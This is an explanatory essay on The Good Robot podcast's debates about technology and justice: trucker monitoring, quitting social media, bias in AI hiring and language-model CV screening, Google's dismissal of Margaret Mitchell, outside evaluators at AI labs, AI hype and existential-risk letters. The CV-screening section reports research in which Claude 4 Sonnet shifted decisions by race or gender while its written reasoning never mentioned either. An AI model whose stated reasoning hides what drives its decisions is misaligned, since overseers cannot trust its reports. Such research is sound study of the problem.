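None of this deals with the reason drivers are tired. They are paid by the mile, which means that much of their other work is unpaid and every hour of rest costs them money. Levy once talked lightly with a driver about the trade's "cowboy" image. After the interview, he told her that nobody wants to drive 24 hours in a row and that drivers act as if it were fun because they need the money. A more accurate logging device would record his hours better but wouldn't change his pay.

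The country's nearly two million long-haul drivers disagree about the devices. Some like them because they make it harder for rivals to cheat on their hours. Most of the drivers Levy spoke to felt treated like children or criminals. Some had smashed the devices, others had joined protests, and some older drivers said they would quit. Levy pointed out that these older drivers are the safest, so the monitoring may push out the people the industry should want to keep, although she gave no crash figures. The cameras are also worse for some drivers than for others. Drawing on an oral history by Anne Balay, Levy said that some women and non-binary drivers carry a portable toilet because truck stops are dangerous for them, and then their boss puts a camera in the cab.

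According to Boston University's *New Surveillance Technologies ‘Change the Dignity of Work’*, Levy sees the truckers as a leading indicator for other workplaces. Truckers may be an unusual case, since few office workers could kill someone by falling asleep on the job, and a government has less reason to start monitoring office workers. But employers can add tracking software without a government's help.

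Levy does not reject the question of what makes technology good. She told the hosts that no technology can be entirely good or entirely bad, and that the same monitoring could be part of a safer industry if companies also changed how they pay workers. Her research supports Halberstam's view that machines are rarely the root of the problem, but she is more hopeful about what people could do with them.

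### The cost of getting off

Refusal means declining to build or use a technology rather than improving it. Halberstam's version is a short manifesto called "Get Off", which tells people to leave social media. He calls it whimsical, but he is serious about its model, the Argentine feminist Verónica Gago's idea of a general strike that includes unpaid domestic workers and the unemployed. Users would collectively withhold the posts and data that social media companies depend on.

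A strike by users makes more sense than quitting individually. One person who quits Facebook does the company almost no harm and may lose touch with friends, while millions who quit at once could do real damage. But the organisers would have to reach those millions, and the easiest place to reach them is on the platforms.

In the podcast's 2024 episode about the hosts' book, Drage named WhatsApp and Facebook as the classic case of complicity, because activists organise on them and people use them to keep up with their families. Her co-host McInerney said that social media brings her a lot of joy even though it may be bad for society.

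Drage had put a harder case to Halberstam in 2021. Citing the American Civil Liberties Union, she said that in 2015 Baltimore police used Geofeedia, a tool for searching social media by location, to find people at protests over the death of Freddie Gray. They ran the protesters' faces through facial recognition and arrested those who had outstanding warrants. She doubted that many of the protesters would leave Instagram even after that. Halberstam answered with the philosopher Paul Preciado's idea that people are addicted to the technologies that regulate them. Addiction may explain late-night scrolling, but it does not explain well why an organiser stays on the only network where her supporters can find her. Halberstam himself said that the video of George Floyd's killing, which social media helped to spread, had made some difference.

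People who do leave may gain little protection. Hao told McInerney that she had more or less stopped using Facebook, but as a US citizen she was still affected by what its misinformation did to American politics. McInerney added that someone who never posts a picture from a protest can still appear in another person's. The company and the users who stay still make decisions that affect anyone who refuses to take part.

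Halberstam himself joined a surveillance scheme of the kind he criticises, because doing without it is a nuisance for anyone who travels a lot. For five years he belonged to Global Entry, a US programme that speeds frequent travellers through the border if they agree to a deep background check. The government then declined to renew his membership. The only explanation he could think of, which is a guess, was that his passport says Judith while he is publicly known as Jack.

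He does not want his allies to leave technology to others. In the interview, he wanted people of many genders and races to invent new technologies as well as criticise them, and he was interested in people who make web series and reach thousands of viewers without a film studio. His essay in the hosts' 2024 book is titled "Good Technology Is a Fantasy", which sounds like an outright no to the second of the podcast's questions, but his standard of social justice makes sense only if something could meet it.

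Refusal requires less sacrifice when the people who build or buy a system are the ones who refuse. Birhane thinks that much facial recognition and software that supposedly predicts emotion or gender should not exist, because their harms outweigh any benefit. If a company never builds such a system, nobody has to give up their friends to avoid it. Companies seldom turn down a profitable product on their own, so D'Ignazio looks to government regulation and to pressure from activists and employees. Halberstam has less reason to trust governments, since they run the airport scanners and passport checks. But passengers can avoid a scanner only by not flying, so anyone who wants the scanners removed has to persuade the government that installed them.

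## Three disputes and the evidence on them: bias, company accountability and AI hype

Jack Halberstam saw little point in improving recognition machines. Hiring software is a better place to find out whether improvement works, because researchers can change one detail of an application and count who still gets an interview. The podcast's hosts have taken a side here. Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, examined how three companies, Retorio, myInterview and HireVue, advertised software for assessing job interviews. (Mackereth is McInerney's earlier surname.)

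The companies promised to take race and gender out of hiring. Retorio called its models "blind to age, gender, or skin color". Censia sold an anonymous mode that hid candidates' names and gender. Turning it on disabled Censia's gender diversity filter, so recruiters couldn't hide candidates' gender and search by it at the same time.

Drage and Mackereth reply that race and gender are systems of power, so nobody can remove them by deleting a line from a form. They affect how people learn to speak and present themselves, and what an employer hears as confidence. The software also looks for traits the employer has already chosen, often called "culture fit", so it tends to find people who resemble the current staff. A company that buys it may then feel excused from dealing with harassment or unfair pay.

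Their evidence is the companies' marketing. They searched the firms' websites and white papers for the words "bias", "diversity", "race" and "gender", and analysed the results. They did not test the software, most of which is proprietary. The paper is therefore good evidence of what the firms promised and how they thought about race, but it cannot show whom the software rejected.

Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested Retorio's software in 2021. An actor's score for conscientiousness fell when she put on glasses, and her score for neuroticism fell when she wore a headscarf. Adding a bookshelf or art to the background made an Asian test subject seem much more conscientious. Cambridge computer science students later built a similar tool, the Personality Machine, with Drage and Mackereth. Users could get a very different personality reading by changing their expression, clothing, lighting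 or background, according to the University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue*. One of the students, Euan Ong, called the tool a "toy version" of the models they believed companies used, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that any particular product has it.

Drage and Mackereth accept that the Bavarian test did not prove racial bias. But the test does suggest that the software was not measuring personality, which is a more basic fault. Retorio said it compared groups' average scores and would adjust them if they differed. But if a bookshelf can raise someone's conscientiousness score, the scores are unreliable for every group, even when the averages are equal.

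### What happens when a language model reads CVs

Language models that screen CVs are a different technology, and researchers have tested them much more thoroughly. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American job adverts. The two candidates in each pair differed only in their names, which were typical of either Black or white Americans. For each candidate, the model answered yes or no to whether they should get a phone interview.

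GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes for the white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for the Black names. That gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points found in a well-known field experiment with large American employers. None of the later models significantly favoured white names. Most favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most also favoured women over men. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

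These tests gave the models little information about the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made their tests more like real hiring. In a simple test, telling the models not to discriminate almost eliminated the gaps. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared despite the same instructions. These gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

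The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's race or gender changed. Neither race nor gender appeared in its written reasoning for any of them.

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias by changing the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it turns text into as it reads. They averaged the activations for text about Black people and for text about white people, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction representing race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model read a CV, they moved its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. For one direction, the formula is *v′ = v − (v·u − b)u*, where *v* is the activation, *u* is the direction scaled to length one, and *b* is the midpoint along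 *u*.

The edit reduced the gaps in the four open models to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all of them. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college, such as Morehouse, where most students are Black. It lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. An employer who rents a closed model cannot make this edit, because only the developer can reach the activations. The experiments covered just two races and two genders, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions.

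Karvonen and Marks have a good answer to the claim that engineers cannot take this kind of bias out of a model. Inside these models, a signal for race was separate enough to neutralise, although Drage and Mackereth wrote that companies wrongly treat race and gender as attributes they can isolate. Drage and Mackereth's argument about society still holds, because a candidate who couldn't afford an unpaid internship has a thinner CV even after engineers edit the model, and the employer still decides what counts as a good CV.

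Hiding names and other fields is a weaker remedy, as Drage and Mackereth suspected. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 CVs that gave no names and listed the same language skills. The only clues to a candidate's background were in a section on activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended ethnic group about 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were obvious, and right between 9% and 69% of the time when they were faint.

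Yet recognising a candidate's background hardly changed the models' scores. The common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Chen and Xiao also showed that a test's design can make models look biased when they are not. When they forced models to choose between two CVs, minority candidates appeared to win only 39% as often as Anglo ones. When they allowed ties, most models chose a tie at least 94% of the time, and the gap disappeared.

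This helps to explain why published results differ so much. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which models favoured white names in 85% of cases. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one by Vohra and Ravikiran, who published their plan in advance and made 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none showed a reliable effect. Asking a model to rank candidates rather than rate them affected the results about as much as the candidates' names did. An employer who has tested one model with one prompt therefore knows little about bias in the next version.

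Drage's praise for algorithmic reparations suggests that some feminists might welcome a tilt towards Black and female candidates. But nobody announced these tilts or chose their size, and they can disappear when a company updates its model. Gao and colleagues consider a tilt in either direction unfair.

Removing race and gender bias can also leave biases that nobody thought to look for. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models prefer CVs they wrote themselves to equally good ones written by people or other models. That favours applicants who use the same model as the employer. Employers also cannot rely on a person to catch the mistakes. *BiasLab* describes an experiment in which people followed a racially biased AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time, although they chose equally between groups without its help. This weakens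 Margaret Mitchell's case for AI that assists people instead of replacing them.

None of these experiments followed real applicants through a real company's software, but a lawsuit might. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of America's largest companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The Trump administration withdrew official guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, but as Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* points out, the discrimination laws did not change.

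### Mitchell and Google

Mitchell tried for years to change Google from inside. She led its Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, and they wrote the paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", about the risks of large language models, with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. Mitchell told The Good Robot that the paper's main point was that a model is too big when nobody can document what went into it. She said that text from the web over-represents young white American men and contains a lot of hatred of women and Black people.

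By her account, Google told the authors not to publish the paper and would not explain why. Drage had assumed that the paper threatened Google's profits. Mitchell thought it was a fairly dull review of existing research, and blamed misogyny, racism and the way Google promotes people. Staff got promoted for launching products, so anyone who raised doubts about a product could delay a colleague's promotion.

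Google dismissed her in February 2021 and gave a different reason. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against someone it wants to get rid of. Outsiders cannot easily tell, since Google holds most of the evidence.

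Mitchell concluded that employees can change a company only as much as their managers and chief executive allow. Alex Hanna, who also worked on ethical AI at Google, holds a similar view. Both are credible, but people who leave a company are likely to be those whose attempts at reform failed. Someone who quietly stopped a bad product and kept their job would have less reason to discuss it on a podcast, and might not be free to.

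The hosts started out more hopeful about working with industry. Drage, McInerney and their Cambridge colleague Jude Browne interviewed AI practitioners at a multinational technology company about who is responsible when something goes wrong. They argue that responsibility depends on a working culture that lets staff respond to problems and answer for what they build. Drage told Mitchell about data she had helped collect at a big technology company, where people thought that data from Wikipedia wasn't about people and so saw no need to consider its ethics. Better training could correct that mistake, but it would not have helped Mitchell, who knew what was wrong with the data and still couldn't publish.

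Bender prepares her students in case they have to blow the whistle. In The Good Robot episode *Why You Shouldn't Believe the AI Hype*, she said she asks them to decide before they take a job what they would refuse to do, because people can gradually cross a limit without noticing. She also advises them to talk to like-minded colleagues away from the company's devices and software.

Contracts can keep employees quiet. In 2024 former OpenAI employees wrote an open letter that dealt partly with the non-disclosure agreements they had to sign. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, an opinion piece from an AI safety centre at Northwestern University, complained that they should have written about bias, misinformation and loss of control over AI. But the public may never learn about these problems from employees whose contracts forbid them to speak.

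### Looking in from outside

Outsiders can investigate without a manager's permission. Raphael Hernandes, a Cambridge doctoral researcher and a journalist at The Guardian, came on the show in November 2026 to discuss the newspaper's investigation of far-right Facebook groups. According to the episode notes on Moon FM, the investigation covered 16 connected groups and showed how ordinary communities, some with administrators of retirement age, made hostility to immigrants seem normal. It won a European Press Prize.

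Investigations like this depend on data, and Hernandes warned that the big platforms are increasingly closing theirs to independent researchers. A platform can therefore avoid some criticism by stopping outsiders from collecting the evidence, without having to argue with or fire anyone.

In late 2026, however, two AI companies gave some outside testers closer access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, much the same access as its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

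Mitchell says Google blocked her paper outright, so these terms are an improvement on what happened to her. The assessors can also see things that Hernandes cannot. But both companies agreed to these assessors, while Facebook had no say in whether The Guardian investigated it. Readers also can't easily judge whether a redaction is narrow when they can't see what the company took out.

Outside pressure has sometimes changed what companies do. Drage and Mackereth report that HireVue stopped using AI to analyse video interviews after an external audit. Bad publicity and a new Illinois law on video interviews may also have contributed. Mitchell and Bender have both turned to advising policymakers. Bender thinks regulators do best when they see their job as protecting people's rights rather than supporting business, and she praised Lina Khan, who ran America's Federal Trade Commission at the time.

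### Hype and ability

Bender and Hanna host a podcast called *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, which makes fun of inflated claims about AI. When they appeared on The Good Robot in 2024, Hanna defined hype as excitement that plays on people's fear of missing out, mostly to sell something. She distinguished it from snake oil because people who spread hype often believe it themselves, while snake oil sellers set out to fool the customer.

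Bender's first example of an overhyped technology was large language models used to produce text. She argued that nobody means what the text says, "and that is useless". She made an exception for models that help with spelling, translation or transcribing speech, because those start with something a person said or wrote. She would like people to stop saying "artificial intelligence" and name what they are automating.

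Hanna chose software that makes images from text. She said that it takes artists' work without permission and then takes their jobs, and that researchers had found child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train it.

Bender was wrong that such text is useless. In November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far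 outpaced me near the finish line".

Bender's argument fails for proofs, because a theorem is true if every step of its proof is valid, regardless of who or what wrote the proof or what they meant. The argument is better when people need somebody to take responsibility for the words, as with a job reference or a witness statement. Bender also praised librarians' systems for recording where information comes from, and these systems become more useful as machines produce more information.

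The proof shows what a model can do, but it doesn't address Hanna's complaint about artists. An illustrator who has lost work wants to know who gained from it and whether anyone asked her. A more capable model could make her position worse, since it can replace more illustrators. Karen Hao's argument that a few companies control the largest systems also matters more if those systems are powerful.

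People can therefore criticize the companies without doubting the technology. In 2022, Mitchell told The Good Robot that language models were "very powerful" and that people could no longer reliably tell their conversation from a human's. She objected that companies had released them to the public with known biases and no way for people to contest the results. But AI's success in mathematics doesn't show that a video tool can read a job candidate's personality. Drage called some of those tools "snake oil", and buyers still need to test each one on its intended task.

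### The letter about catastrophe

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* lists Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories.

Drage and McInerney criticised the letter in the Good Robot episode *The Future of Life's Call for a Pause on 'Giant AI'*. According to the episode notes, they objected to people calling large language models "foundational", as if they were inevitable, and to talk of an AI race. They also asked why AI's long-term harms get far more attention than its immediate ones, and how race and gender affect what people count as a risk to human existence. They later re-uploaded the episode because they had wrongly called the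 philosopher Nick Bostrom a founder of the institute.

The complaint about inevitability applies more to the companies than to the letter. The letter ends with the point that "society has hit pause on other technologies", which makes sense only if people can stop this one too, as the hosts also believe.

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, in The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, criticise thinkers about existential risk for treating genocide as less important than human extinction, and for speculating about the future without learning from history. If only extinction counts as the worst outcome, a disaster that destroys one people can look minor. But someone can reject that ranking and still want to prevent extinction, which would also kill the people Schuster and Woods are worried about.

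If catastrophe distracts from present harm, people should do less about present harm as they worry more about catastrophe. The hosts could be right about unequal attention even if this doesn't happen, since concern about one danger may also make people more willing to regulate the other. The CASMI piece, for example, lists bias and loss of control together as dangers and calls for action on both. The two concerns are more likely to compete where money or staff are short. A regulator with ten investigators has to decide how many will look at hiring software and how many at the most advanced models.

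The Riemann proof makes it harder to dismiss warnings about very capable systems as advertising for weak ones, though it does not show that AI will cause a catastrophe. In its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute went further than a pause and called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition is close to what many of the podcast's guests want, because it gives people outside the companies a say in whether the technology gets built. The institute would still have to explain how the public could give or withhold consent, and whether a majority in rich countries could consent on behalf of everyone else.
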